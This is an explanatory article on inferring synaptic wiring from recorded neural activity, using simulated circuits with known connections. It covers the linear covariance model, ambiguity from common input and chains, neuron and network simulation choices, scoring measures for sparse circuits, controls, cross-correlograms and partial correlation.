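# Inferring connectivity from activity in simulated circuits with known wiring

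## Wiring, activity and the problem of inferring one from the other

Connectivity inference means working out which neurons in a circuit connect to which, and how strongly, from recordings of their activity alone. Neuroscientists have devised many methods for this and still dispute how far to trust them. The problem is difficult because quite different wirings can produce much the same activity. In a simulated circuit, however, the experimenter specifies every connection in advance and can check each inferred connection against the true one.

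### Neurons, synapses and the weight matrix

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike lasts about a thousandth of a second and looks much like the next, so a neuron's output is essentially a list of the times at which it fired. A spike travels along the axon, the long branch that reaches out to other cells, to synapses, the points of contact between cells. A spike at an excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and one at an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely. One input usually has little effect by itself. A neuron in the cortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, has thousands of inputs and fires when their sum is large enough.

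The wiring of a circuit of N neurons can be written as an N-by-N weight matrix W. The entry W_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. It is positive for excitation, negative for inhibition, and zero where there is no synapse. Row i therefore lists the inputs to neuron i, and column j lists the outputs of neuron j. Most simulations follow Dale's law, a rule of thumb from biology that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, so the nonzero entries in each column share a sign. Most entries are zero. In the simulated cell cultures of *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026), only 1 to 4 percent of the possible connections exist.

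The order of the two indices is a convention that not everyone follows. *Ensemble learning and ground-truth validation of synaptic connectivity inferred from spike trains* (Donner, Bartram and colleagues, 2024) puts the sender first when writing a connection from i to j. Anyone who scores one group's inferred matrix against another group's true one has to check the order, because transposing a matrix reverses the direction of every connection.

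### Why not just look at the wiring?

Electron microscopy is the most complete way to see synapses. Researchers cut a piece of brain into very thin slices, photograph each slice, and use software to trace every cell from one picture to the next. *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* (Allen Institute) describes a cubic millimetre of mouse brain mapped this way, with more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses across more than 25,000 slices. The largest whole nervous system mapped, by number of neurons, is that of the male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, mapped through a decade-long partnership. Much of the labour is proofreading, in which people check and correct the software's tracing, and this still takes years for a fly.

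Larger brains are much harder to map. E11 Bio (2024), an organisation that works on brain mapping, estimated that a mouse brain is about 6,500 times the size of a fly's, and expected mapping one mouse brain by electron microscopy to cost more than the Human Genome Project. Nobody can yet map a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons.

The patch clamp is a more direct test for a handful of cells. The experimenter attaches a fine glass pipette to each of several neurons, makes one of them fire, and watches for a response in the others. This measures the sign, strength and reliability of a synapse, which a photograph does not show. But the method is slow. Donner and colleagues cite recordings of up to twelve neurons at once, which covers 132 possible connections.

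Recording activity is far easier than mapping wiring. Electrode arrays pick up spikes from many neurons at once, and calcium imaging, which uses molecules that glow when a cell fires, can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, though at only about two images a second. The animal stays alive, so experimenters can record from it again a week later or after it has learned something. If wiring could be inferred from activity, a few hours of recording could replace years of slicing and proofreading, and experimenters could compare the same circuit before and after a change.

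### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Part of the trouble with this field is that "connectivity" has three meanings. Structural connectivity is the set of synapses that exist, with their signs and strengths (W). Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activities of neurons, so two neurons are functionally connected if the activity of one helps to predict the activity of the other, whatever the reason. Effective connectivity is the directed influence of one neuron on another, estimated from activity.

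The term "effective connectivity" is used inconsistently. *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity* defines it as the structural wiring together with a model of how each node behaves. In theoretical work it often has a narrower meaning, the effective weight V, which is the synaptic weight multiplied by the receiving neuron's gain, or how strongly that neuron responds to input. If strong inhibition holds a neuron so far from firing that ordinary input has no effect on it, the effective weights onto it are close to zero, even though its synapses would still be visible under a microscope. When the inhibition is removed, the effective weights return without any change in structure.

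Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* for decades. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while imaging the rest of its brain, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals spread differently from what models based on the anatomy predicted. Using mutant worms, they traced part of the difference to extrasynaptic signalling, in which chemicals carry signals between cells outside the synapses, so one neuron can influence another even when a wiring diagram shows no synapse between them.

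### The linear model

To see how wiring shapes activity one needs a model, and the simplest useful one is linear. Let x_i be the amount by which neuron i is more or less active than its own average, over a window long enough for its inputs to take effect. Then

x = Wx + noise.

Each neuron's fluctuation is the weighted sum of the other neurons' fluctuations, plus some noise of its own. The noise stands for everything that does not come from inside the circuit, and the model treats it as independent from neuron to neuron. Moving Wx to the left gives (I − W)x = noise, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore x = (I − W)⁻¹ × noise. The covariance matrix C, whose entry C_ij measures how far neurons i and j rise and fall together, follows directly:

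C = (I − W)⁻¹ D (I − W)⁻ᵀ.

D is a diagonal matrix that holds the noise variances, and the superscript −T means the inverse, transposed.

The inverse looks opaque, but it has a plain meaning, because one can expand it as a series:

(I − W)⁻¹ = I + W + W² + W³ + …

The i, j entry of W² sums W_ik × W_kj over every intermediate neuron k, which covers all the two-step paths from j to i. W³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The i, j entry of the inverse therefore sums the products of the weights along every path from j to i. A path with an odd number of inhibitory synapses contributes a negative term, and a path that includes a loop adds another term for each extra lap. Two neurons covary to the extent that noise from the same source reaches both of them, by any path.

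Pernice, Staude and colleagues (2011), in *How Structure Determines Correlations in Neuronal Networks*, use this expansion to trace correlations back to small patterns of wiring. They state that it works only if every eigenvalue of W has a magnitude below one. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one pass through the synapses rescales a particular pattern of activity. With a factor of 0.5, a pattern comes back at half size, then a quarter, and the total is twice the original activity. With a factor of 0.9, the total is ten times the original, and most of it has travelled along long, indirect paths. Pernice and colleagues call a network strongly recurrent when the largest eigenvalue is close to one in magnitude. In such networks, a direct synapse contributes only a small part of a covariance, and inference is least accurate.

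The formula assumes that neurons are linear, but real neurons have a threshold, cannot fire at a negative rate, and need a moment to recover after a spike. Pernice and colleagues applied the formula to simulated spiking neurons whose firing rates go up and down in proportion to the spikes they receive. In this case, x is a spike count over a long window, and D holds the average firing rates. The formula predicted most rates and correlations accurately, even though the simulation, unlike the theory, cut off negative rates. The predicted rates were noticeably wrong mainly for neurons that fired little.

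Clark (2026), in *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, showed that a large nonlinear network with random connections has approximately the same covariance matrix as a linear network with the same connections, driven by independent noise. This holds even when the nonlinear network is chaotic and receives no outside noise. The typical relative error for one pair of neurons shrinks with the square root of network size, so it should be about ten times smaller in a network of 10,000 neurons than in a network of 100. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, derived a formula of the same form as the linear network's for a wide range of models, including common spiking ones. Their formula applies separately at each frequency of the activity. It requires a stationary, asynchronous state, in which the neurons do not fluctuate together,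 so it does not cover a culture that fires in network-wide bursts.

Wakhloo and Mizera's formula replaces the linear model's W with V, in which each row of W is multiplied by the receiving neuron's gain. Even a perfect inference from activity therefore recovers only the relative strengths of the inputs to each neuron. Comparing an input to one neuron with an input to another requires separate knowledge of their gains.

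### Three circuits, one correlation

Take two neurons, A and B, and a third, H. Give each of them noise of variance 1.

Suppose A excites B directly with strength 0.25 and H has no connections. A passes a quarter of each of its fluctuations to B, and the covariance of A and B is 0.25.

Now suppose that synapse is deleted and H excites both A and B, each with strength 0.5. Neither A nor B affects the other, but both become more active when H is unusually active. This common input gives them a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5, again 0.25.

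Alternatively, A could excite H with strength 0.5 and H could excite B with strength 0.5. In this chain, A influences B only through H, and the covariance is again 0.25.

Someone who recorded only A and B could not tell the three circuits apart. The variances of A and B differ a little between the circuits, but nobody knows the noise in advance, and small changes to the noise and the weights would make the variances match too. A synapse from B to A would also fit the recordings, since a covariance has no direction.

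Recording H distinguishes the direct synapse from the other two circuits, because only with the direct synapse does H covary with neither A nor B. It does not distinguish common input from the chain, because with suitable weights and noise, each can produce any covariance matrix over the three neurons that the other can. This ambiguity does not matter for deciding whether A has a synapse onto B, since it has none in either circuit. It does matter for predicting the effect of silencing A, which would change B's activity in the chain but not with common input.

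The ambiguity gets worse with size. A covariance matrix for N neurons contains N(N + 1)/2 distinct numbers, but the N(N − 1) possible connections and N noise variances make N² unknowns. For 100 neurons, that is 5,050 equations for 10,000 unknowns, even with a perfect recording of every cell. Inferring the connections therefore requires something more, such as an assumption that most weights are zero or experiments that perturb individual neurons. Timing may also help. Wakhloo and Mizera found that shorter paths produce faster peaks in the correlation between two spike trains, so the effect of a direct synapse appears sooner after a spike than that of a two-step path.

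According to *A unified view on weakly correlated recurrent networks*, converging and diverging connections dominate the architecture of cortical networks, and common input comes with them. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* illustrates the effect of chains at the scale of brain regions, where a sparse set of effective connections produces a much denser set of functional ones because all regions along a path become statistically dependent. Two neurons that share input from a third can be functionally connected without a synapse between them, so functional connections are not always a subset of structural ones, contrary to the description in the review *Functional connectivity in in vitro neuronal assemblies*.

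### Why test on simulations, and what such tests leave open

Checking an inferred connection requires an independent record of the wiring, which for living tissue is usually missing or covers only a few cells. In a simulation, the wiring W is known by construction. The experimenter can also record every spike of every neuron for as long as they choose to run the simulation, and can change one condition while holding the others fixed.

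Barjuan and colleagues made use of all this. They simulated cultures of 512 neurons under many combinations of excitatory strength and background noise, inferred the wiring from the spikes with a single method, and compared the result with the truth. Accuracy depended heavily on the conditions. At the strictest of three thresholds, and in the most favourable conditions, only about half of the inferred connections existed. In a real culture nobody could have computed that number, and the inferred diagram would have looked just as convincing. (How to score such a comparison fairly, when nearly all possible connections are absent, is a problem of its own.)

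However, a method that works on simulated neurons may not work on real ones. In the simulations of Barjuan and colleagues, excitatory and inhibitory neurons follow the same equations with the same parameters and differ only in the sign and strength of their output, whereas real cell types differ in many other ways. The simulated neurons also interact only through W, so a test like this doesn't cover the extrasynaptic signals that Randi and colleagues found in the worm.

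A subtler problem is circularity. If the simulation generates spikes from the same equations the estimator is based on, a high score shows that the algebra and code are correct, but it shows little about how well the estimator works under model mismatch, when the process that generated the activity differs from the model used for inference.

A failure in simulation is probably more informative than a success. If an estimator cannot recover the wiring from a complete recording of a simplified circuit, there is little reason to trust it on a partial recording of a complicated one. A failure may still not carry over to the tissue being studied, since some simulated regimes, such as network-wide bursting, could be harder to infer wiring from.

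Tests on living tissue can help narrow the gap. Donner and colleagues scored the same methods on simulated networks and on real cultures in which patch-clamp recordings had established some of the connections. A much larger test may come from Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project that recorded the brain activity of a young zebrafish and then mapped the wiring of the same animal, about 140,000 neurons. The project estimates that proofreading the map takes about 35 person-years, and this work is not finished. Outside groups can already request draft versions if they agree not to submit papers based on them before December 2027.

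## Building the simulated circuit and scoring the inferred wiring

To test an estimator on a simulated circuit, researchers must decide how each neuron behaves, how the neurons connect and what to record. These decisions can change the score as much as the choice of estimator does.

### The neuron model

The linear rate unit of the equation x = Wx + noise, which has an activity level but no spikes, takes the least computation to simulate. If each unit depends on the other units' activity a moment earlier, the circuit becomes an autoregressive process and produces a time series. Rodrigues and Andrade (2015), in *Synthetic neuronal datasets for benchmarking directed functional connectivity metrics*, timed several ways of generating test data for two connected nodes. An autoregressive process took about one second to generate 60 seconds of signal, while coupled oscillators, in which each node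 represents a population of neurons, took about three minutes. The autoregressive process also gives the most control, because one can solve for the coefficient that produces a chosen strength of influence.

A generalized linear model (GLM) simulates individual spikes. Each neuron sums the spikes it has received, weighted by synaptic strength and fading with time. A function converts this sum into a firing rate, and the simulator draws spikes at random at that rate. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* (Zaytsev, Morrison and Deger, 2015) uses an exponential function. In the simplest Hawkes process, the rate instead rises in proportion to the sum.

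The voltage of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron adds up its input and leaks back towards a resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. *Ensemble stacking mitigates biases in inference of synaptic connectivity* (Chambers, Levy and colleagues, 2018) uses a threshold of −48 millivolts, a reset to −70 millivolts, and a silent period of one millisecond after each spike. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable, which tracks recovery after a spike. With four adjustable parameters, it can reproduce twenty firing patterns of real neurons, including bursts. The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the currents through the cell membrane that produce the spike. It is the most realistic of these models and the slowest to simulate, so large simulations usually don't use it.

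More realistic simulations take more computing time and are also harder to score. When neurons have a threshold, the effective weights V differ from W, so the tester has to decide which of the two an estimator should recover.

### The wiring

The usual choice is random sparse wiring, in which every possible connection exists with the same probability. Donner and colleagues used a probability of 0.05, and Zaytsev and colleagues used 0.2. Zaytsev and colleagues regard random wiring as a worst case because it contains no pattern that an estimator could exploit, and Chambers and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this view. However, in *Identification of excitatory-inhibitory links and network topology in large-scale neuronal assemblies*, a correlation method did worse on a network with a few very highly connected neurons than on random networks.

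Structured wiring can make inference easier or harder. In a ring, the strength of a connection depends only on the distance between two neurons around a circle, so it is easy to see whether an estimator's errors depend on distance. In a modular network, most connections stay within small groups. Barjuan and colleagues recovered a larger share of the connections in more modular networks, probably because activity had fewer indirect routes to take.

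Building structure into the simulated network also allows a test of whether the inferred wiring is useful. Zaytsev and colleagues embedded a chain of ten groups of 50 neurons in a random network, with the excitatory cells of each group connected to every cell of the next. They inferred the wiring from two hours of activity in which the chain never fired, then found the chain by grouping neurons with similar connections. When they stimulated the first group in a simulation of the inferred network, activity travelled down the chain as it did in the original.

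Wiring copied from a measured connectome has a realistic pattern, but the experimenter has to supply the strength of each synapse and the properties of each neuron.

Synapse strength and network size both affect how well the wiring can be inferred. Zaytsev and colleagues made inhibitory synapses five times as strong as excitatory ones, and in their first test they misclassified about 7,300 excitatory connections and no inhibitory ones. According to *Evaluation of the Performance of Information Theory-Based Methods and Cross-Correlation*, the methods it compares work well on networks of five to ten neurons but get worse rapidly as networks become more realistic.

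Most simulated circuits also need outside input to keep firing. If each neuron receives independent noise, the input creates no correlations between neurons. Donner and colleagues made the task harder by feeding in spikes recorded from a real culture. Each recorded cell reached about a tenth of the simulated neurons, so the simulated neurons shared input from outside the circuit.

### The recording

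A simulator gives exact spike times, but many estimators first group spikes into time bins. Chambers and colleagues tried bins from 1 to 80 milliseconds and generally got the best results with 5 or 10. A wide bin often contains both a spike and the spike it triggers, so their order is lost.

Real recordings are often blurrier than the simulator's spike trains. To imitate calcium imaging, the simulator must turn each spike into a slow rise and fall of light and sample it at the camera's frame rate. A field potential, the summed electrical signal of many neurons near an electrode, is even blurrier. Rodrigues and Andrade approximated it by averaging the conductance of the excitatory synapses in a simulated column of 5,000 neurons. The ground truth in that case is the connection between two columns, so a good score is not evidence that the method can find individual synapses.

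Recording every neuron makes the wiring easier to infer because no unrecorded neuron in the circuit can supply common input. *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons* identifies this as the most important condition for expecting any match between the inferred and true networks. Wakhloo and Mizera made the task harder by recording only 200 of 1,000 neurons.

They also recorded for 5.6 hours, about a hundred times as long as the 200 seconds that Barjuan and colleagues recorded. Zaytsev and colleagues found that the noise in their inferred weights fell as the inverse square root of the recording time, so halving the noise takes four times as much data. Many methods look better on recordings of several hours than they would on a ten-minute experiment.

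### Matched and mismatched tests

A test is matched if the estimator assumes the same model that generated the activity, and mismatched if it does not.

Zaytsev and colleagues ran both kinds. They first simulated 1,000 GLM neurons for an hour and fitted a GLM to the spikes, supplying the correct time constant and transmission delay. For this model, the fit has a single best solution that approaches the true weights as the recording gets longer, so any remaining errors must come from limited data or numerical precision. The fit assigned the wrong type (excitatory, inhibitory or absent) to 0.73 percent of the million possible connections.

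They then generated the spikes with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and fitted the same GLM. This time they chose the time constant and delay that best predicted spikes held back from the fit, rather than supplying them. The error rate was 0.70 percent, so the wrong spiking mechanism did no harm. In the last version, they gave every neuron and synapse parameters that varied by 20 to 40 percent around the average, while the fit still assumed one time constant and one delay for all of them. The error rate rose to 5.99 percent. A penalty that pushes weak weights towards zero reduced it to 3.64 percent.

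This is good evidence that a GLM can tolerate some model mismatch, but the mismatch was mild. The fit used the spikes of every neuron, each neuron's outside input was independent, and the network did not burst, so the test does not show whether a GLM can tolerate unrecorded neurons, shared input or bursting.

It is easy to accidentally test an inference method on simulated data that match its assumptions. Rodrigues and Andrade note that most connectivity measures fit an autoregressive model, so autoregressive data may not challenge them. Classifiers trained on simulated circuits have a similar problem. Donner and colleagues trained a neural network on 25 simulated circuits and scored it on new circuits from the same simulator. They also changed the recorded input and tested on living cultures, which makes their result more convincing than the simulated score alone.

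A matched test is still worth running first, because if an estimator fails on data from its own model, the cause is a bug, too little data or a problem with no unique solution.

### Counting correct and false connections

Most estimators give every ordered pair of neurons a score. A threshold turns the scores into a diagram, and each pair then falls into one of four groups. True positives are real connections that the diagram includes, and false negatives are real connections that it misses. False positives are reported connections that do not exist, and true negatives are absent connections that the diagram correctly leaves out. From these counts come the usual measures:

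- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real connections that the diagram includes.
- The false positive rate is the share of absent connections that the diagram wrongly includes.
- Precision is the share of reported connections that are real.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

Papers use different names for the same measure. Chambers and colleagues compare methods by how many connections each can report while 80 percent of the reported connections are real. They call that 80 percent a true positive rate, although most others would call it precision.

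A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. This area is probably the most common score in the field, but it can be very misleading for sparse circuits.

A circuit of 512 neurons has 512 × 511 = 261,632 ordered pairs. If 1 percent are connected, there are about 2,616 connections and 259,016 unconnected pairs. An estimator with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 5 percent would be close to the ideal top left corner of an ROC plot. But it would detect about 2,355 real connections and report about 12,951 false ones. The inferred diagram would contain about 15,300 connections, nearly six times the true number, and only about 15 percent of them would be real.

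The same recall and false positive rate would look quite different in a denser circuit:

| Measure | 1% of pairs connected | 20% of pairs connected |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of all pairs classified correctly | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Precision | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The last row is the correlation between the true and inferred yes-or-no answers over all pairs. Donner and colleagues use it together with average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gives an average precision about equal to the density of the circuit, so a score of 0.3 is poor when 20 percent of pairs are connected but impressive when only 1 percent are.

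The example is realistic. In the sparsest networks of Barjuan and colleagues, where about 1 percent of pairs are connected, the best recall at the loosest threshold was 0.90 and the best precision was 0.16. A precision of 0.15 would still help an experimenter looking for connected pairs with a patch clamp, who would succeed about once in seven tries instead of once in a hundred. But the diagram would be too unreliable to use as a map of the circuit. For half the reported connections to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall below 1 percent.

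The total error rate can be as misleading as the ROC curve. In a circuit with 1 percent of its pairs connected, a diagram with no connections has an error rate of only 1 percent. Zaytsev and colleagues reduced their total error from 5.99 to 3.64 percent by adding the penalty. But their counts imply that recall for excitatory connections fell from about 0.94 to 0.82 while precision rose from about 0.76 to 0.96, so whether the penalty improved the diagram depends on its intended use.

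Scoring also requires deciding which connections belong in the ground truth. Chambers and colleagues count a synapse only if its target fired at least once in the same time bin as the sender or in the next one, since other synapses leave no trace in the spikes. This kept 35 to 72 percent of the synapses, depending on the network and the bin width. The choice is defensible, but recall measured this way can't be compared with recall over all synapses.

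### Strengths, signs and Jacobians

An inferred wiring diagram can have every connection in the right place and still get the strengths wrong. The usual check is the correlation between true and inferred strengths. *From correlation to causation* uses this correlation alongside ROC area and average precision, and notes that it accounts for strength and sign but is less suited to showing whether a connection exists. Correlation also ignores overall scale, so an estimator that tripled every true weight would still have a correlation of 1.

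A correlation over the whole matrix also penalises an estimator for differences in gain between neurons, which it cannot recover from activity. It is fairer to compare the result with V, as Wakhloo and Mizera do, or to compute the correlation separately for each receiving neuron.

Some estimators produce scores without a sign. Mutual information measures how much one neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about another's, so it is high for any strong relationship, including one in which a neuron tends to be silent after another fires. Chambers and colleagues were looking for excitatory synapses, and many of their highest-scoring pairs had negative correlations and no synapse. When they gave each score the sign of the correlation, the number of connections they could report at 80 percent precision rose from 297 to 1,987 in one network.

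Donner and colleagues score excitatory and inhibitory connections separately, which is best because a combined score can be high even when an estimator misses nearly all the inhibitory connections. *Learning neural connectivity from firing activity* goes further and reports precision and recall for excitatory, inhibitory and absent connections. If a neuron's inferred connections violate Dale's law, some of them are probably wrong, so this kind of sign error can be detected even without ground truth.

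Some models, such as a neural network trained to predict activity, have no weight matrix to compare with the true wiring. The network may have thousands of parameters, none of which corresponds to a synapse. One can still compute its Jacobian, a matrix whose entry J_ij is the change in unit i's next state per small change in unit j's current state. For a linear circuit in which the next state is W times the current state plus noise, the Jacobian is exactly W. For a nonlinear circuit, the Jacobian depends on the state, and its entries shrink where a neuron's response has levelled off.

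In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested models of a simulated zebrafish circuit. They averaged each model's Jacobian over 11 states, setting all units to the same level in each state, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with outside input switched off. They did the same for the true circuit, then took the square root of the summed squared differences between the two matrices. The method works on any differentiable model, but a real circuit may never visit states in which every neuron is equally active. A few large errors can also dominate the sum. As a second check, Lueckmann and colleagues activated one unit at a time and compared how the model and the true circuit settled over the next 256 steps.

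### Controls

A good test includes a trivial baseline. Chambers and colleagues counted how often one neuron fired in the bin after another. The raw count identified no connections at 80 percent precision. Because the count is high for any pair of active neurons, they estimated its expected value from each neuron's average score with all its other partners, subtracted that, and divided by the typical spread. The corrected count did as well as the best of the more complex single measures.

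In circuits with spatial structure, the baseline should use position too. The sparsest networks of Barjuan and colleagues have about 2,600 connections, more than half of them inside modules of eight neurons. The modules contain only 64 × 8 × 7 = 3,584 ordered pairs of neurons, so guessing that all of these pairs are connected, without using the activity, would give a precision of roughly 0.36 or better and a recall above 0.5. That precision is more than twice the best that the estimator reached at its loosest threshold, though the estimator's recall there was much higher.

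The test should also use several networks. Pairs in one network share neurons and activity, so a quarter of a million pairs provide far fewer independent trials. Chambers and colleagues built six networks from the same recipe, and the number of spikes available for inference still differed twofold between them. Barjuan and colleagues built ten networks for each axon length. Donner and colleagues took three groups of neurons from each simulation, which shows less about how much the result depends on the particular network.

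The choice of activity regimes needs the same care, because testing only the extremes can miss a drop in performance between them. Donner and colleagues simulated low, intermediate and high rates of network-wide bursting. One method, which fits a small GLM to the time differences between two neurons' spikes, had an average precision of 0.76, 0.65 and 0.79, respectively.

The threshold should come from a rule that would also work on real tissue, but many tests set it using the ground truth. *Small-worldness favours network inference in synthetic neural networks* chooses the threshold that gives the inferred network as many connections as the true one. *BACE* (2025), which trains a neural network to forecast activity, keeps the two strongest inputs to each unit because the true number is two. When the inferred and true networks have the same number of connections, there are as many false connections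 as missed ones, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. These scores measure how well an estimator ranks the pairs, but in real tissue nobody knows how many connections there should be. *A systematic framework for functional connectivity measures* calls the choice of threshold for real data an unresolved problem.

Several methods partly solve this problem. Zaytsev and colleagues fitted three overlapping bell curves to the inferred weights, for inhibitory, absent and excitatory connections, and assigned each weight to the most likely curve. This worked until they varied the neurons' parameters, when the weights no longer formed bell curves and they switched to a cruder grouping method. Barjuan and colleagues tried keeping only scores more than one, two or three standard deviations above the average. With the strictest cutoff, they still found too many connections in their sparsest networks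 and, on average, too few in their densest.

Donner and colleagues also shifted each spike by a small random amount, which destroys the precise timing that synapses produce, and kept only the connections whose scores were unlikely in the shifted data. They applied this rule with seven methods to recordings from six cultures. The methods classified between 1 and 9 percent of pairs as connected.

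## Correlation and partial correlation

The oldest way to find a synapse in recorded spikes is to count how often one neuron fires just after another, and it is still common. *Inference of Monosynaptic Connections from Parallel Spike Trains* (Kobayashi and Shinomoto, 2024) reviewed 115 papers on inferring connections that pass through a single synapse, and 26 of them used this kind of count.

### The cross-correlogram

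A cross-correlogram is a histogram of the time differences between the spikes of a reference neuron, A, and a target neuron, B. Each difference is the time of B's spike minus the time of A's, so it is positive when B fired after A. The histogram includes every pair of spikes, one from each neuron, that are within, say, 50 milliseconds of each other, usually in bins of about a millisecond.

If the two neurons are independent, the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. Its height, the baseline, is the number of A's spikes times B's firing rate times the bin width. Suppose both neurons fire five times a second for ten minutes. A fires 3,000 spikes, so a one-millisecond bin contains 3,000 × 5 × 0.001 = 15 pairs of spikes on average. Chance typically moves the count up or down by √15, or about 4.

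Now suppose that A excites B, and that one in every 50 of A's spikes triggers an extra spike in B two to four milliseconds later. This adds 60 pairs to two bins, raising each from about 15 to about 45. An analyst would read this narrow peak just to the right of zero as an excitatory synapse from A to B. A peak just to the left of zero would suggest a synapse from B to A, and a dip would suggest inhibition. The delay must be short because a spike takes only a few milliseconds to reach its target and change the target's chance of firing.

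Kobayashi and Shinomoto credit the correlogram method to Perkel, Gerstein and Moore, whose *Neuronal Spike Trains and Stochastic Point Processes* (1967) showed how to test whether two nerve cells are independent and, if they are not, how to diagnose the cause. The paper illustrated its statistics on simulated cells, so connectivity inference has been tried out on simulations since the correlogram was introduced.

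Aertsen and Gerstein (1985), in *Evaluation of neuronal connectivity*, wrote a simulator that generated spikes from networks of specified structure. They found that cross-correlation was up to ten times as sensitive to excitation as to inhibition. One reason may be that, in the example above, an excitatory synapse can add any number of pairs to a bin, but an inhibitory one can remove at most the 15 already there. If it blocks a fifth of B's spikes, the count falls from 15 to 12, a drop smaller than the usual chance variation. With 5.6 hours of recording, the same bin would contain about 504 pairs, and the inhibitory synapse would remove about 101, compared with a chance variation of about 22. A short recording is therefore likely to produce a diagram with too few inhibitory connections, and a flat correlogram is weak evidence that two neurons are unconnected.

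### Peaks without a synapse

A peak in the correlogram shows only that B tends to fire shortly after A. In a later chapter, Aertsen and Gerstein attribute peaks and troughs to three sources: a stimulus that drives both neurons, shared input from unobserved neurons, and a direct connection. Most refinements of the correlogram try to use timing to isolate the direct connection.

The shift predictor corrects for correlation caused by the stimulus. The experimenter presents the same stimulus many times and pairs A's spikes from one presentation with B's spikes from another. Any peak in this shifted correlogram must come from the stimulus, because a synapse cannot link spikes from separate presentations. Subtracting the shifted correlogram from the original removes the stimulus's contribution, but not that of shared input that does not repeat with the stimulus.

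Donner and colleagues jittered their spikes, shifting them by small random amounts, which controls for slow fluctuations in background activity. Shifts of a few milliseconds remove a sharp peak from the correlogram but preserve the effect of slow fluctuations, so a peak counts as a synapse only if it is higher than in nearly all the jittered correlograms. Jittering fails when the shared input is fast. If an unrecorded neuron excites neuron A after one millisecond and neuron B after three, the correlogram of A and B has a sharp peak at two milliseconds, as it would if there were a synapse from A to B.

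A third approach, GLMCC, fits the correlogram with a smooth curve for the background plus a brief effect on each side of zero delay for the two possible synapses. Kobayashi and Shinomoto report that it was more accurate than the plain correlogram and jittering on simulated networks of 1,000 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and 10,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. They are not neutral, since they helped develop GLMCC, but they warn that developers tend to prefer simulated data on which their own method does well, and they want a third party to organise a competition. Their group later revised GLMCC because many correlograms from living tissue have a sharp cusp at zero delay, which caused the method to infer false connections. Tests on simulated data can miss this kind of error if the simulated neurons do not produce the cusp.

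Correlograms from real brains often reveal few connections. Kobayashi and Shinomoto cite a 2004 study of rat cortex that detected connections in 0.2 percent of 60,000 neuron pairs, or about 120. The low rate probably reflects the method's low sensitivity as well as sparse wiring.

### Partial correlation

A correlogram uses only two neurons at a time, even if the experimenter has recorded hundreds, whereas partial correlation also uses the others. It is the correlation that remains between two neurons after subtracting from each the activity predicted by all the other recorded neurons. In practice, one computes it by inverting the covariance matrix. If K is the inverse, the partial correlation of neurons i and j is −K_ij / √(K_ii × K_jj).

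Two small circuits illustrate an advantage and a drawback of this approach. Both use the linear model x = Wx + noise, with every weight equal to 0.5 and every noise variance equal to 1.

The first is the common-input circuit from earlier, in which A excites B and C. B and C are not connected to each other, but their covariance is 0.25. B's activity is 0.5 × A plus its own noise, so its variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the same holds for C. The correlation of B and C is therefore 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. Subtracting 0.5 × A from each leaves only their independent noises, so their partial correlation given A is 0.

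In the second circuit, A and B both excite C but are not connected to each other. They are independent, so their correlation is 0. C has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5 and a covariance of 0.5 with each of the other two, so the best prediction of A or B from C is C/3. After subtracting this prediction, A and B each have a variance of 1 − 0.25/1.5 = 5/6, and their covariance is 0 − 0.25/1.5 = −1/6. Their partial correlation given C is therefore −0.2. If C is unusually active while A is quiet, B is probably active, so once C is known, A and B tend to vary in opposite directions, as if one inhibited the other.

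| Circuit | Unconnected pair | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common input: A excites B and C | B and C | 0.2 | 0 |
| Common target: A and B excite C | A and B | 0 | −0.2 |

Correlation produces a false connection in the first circuit but not the second, and partial correlation does the opposite. *ToolConnect*, which presents a software toolbox for recordings of cell cultures, calls partial correlation's error the marrying-parents effect and treats it as intrinsic to the method. *Discordant attributes of structural and functional brain connectivity* describes the same error between brain regions as a case of Berkson's paradox.

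The error follows from the algebra. Inverting the covariance formula of the linear model gives K = (I − W)ᵀ D⁻¹ (I − W). When every noise variance is 1 and no neuron connects to itself, the entry for two different neurons is

K_ij = −W_ij − W_ji + Σ_k W_ki × W_kj.

The covariance sums over paths of every length, but its inverse contains only direct connections and shared targets, so the effects of chains, loops and common input drop out. This simplification requires recording every neuron. The two direct weights between a pair of neurons also appear only as a sum, so the inverse cannot show which neuron sends and which receives.

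Shared targets can also hide a real synapse. If A excites B with weight 0.5, and both excite two other neurons with the same weight, then K_AB = −0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0, so the partial correlation of A and B is zero.

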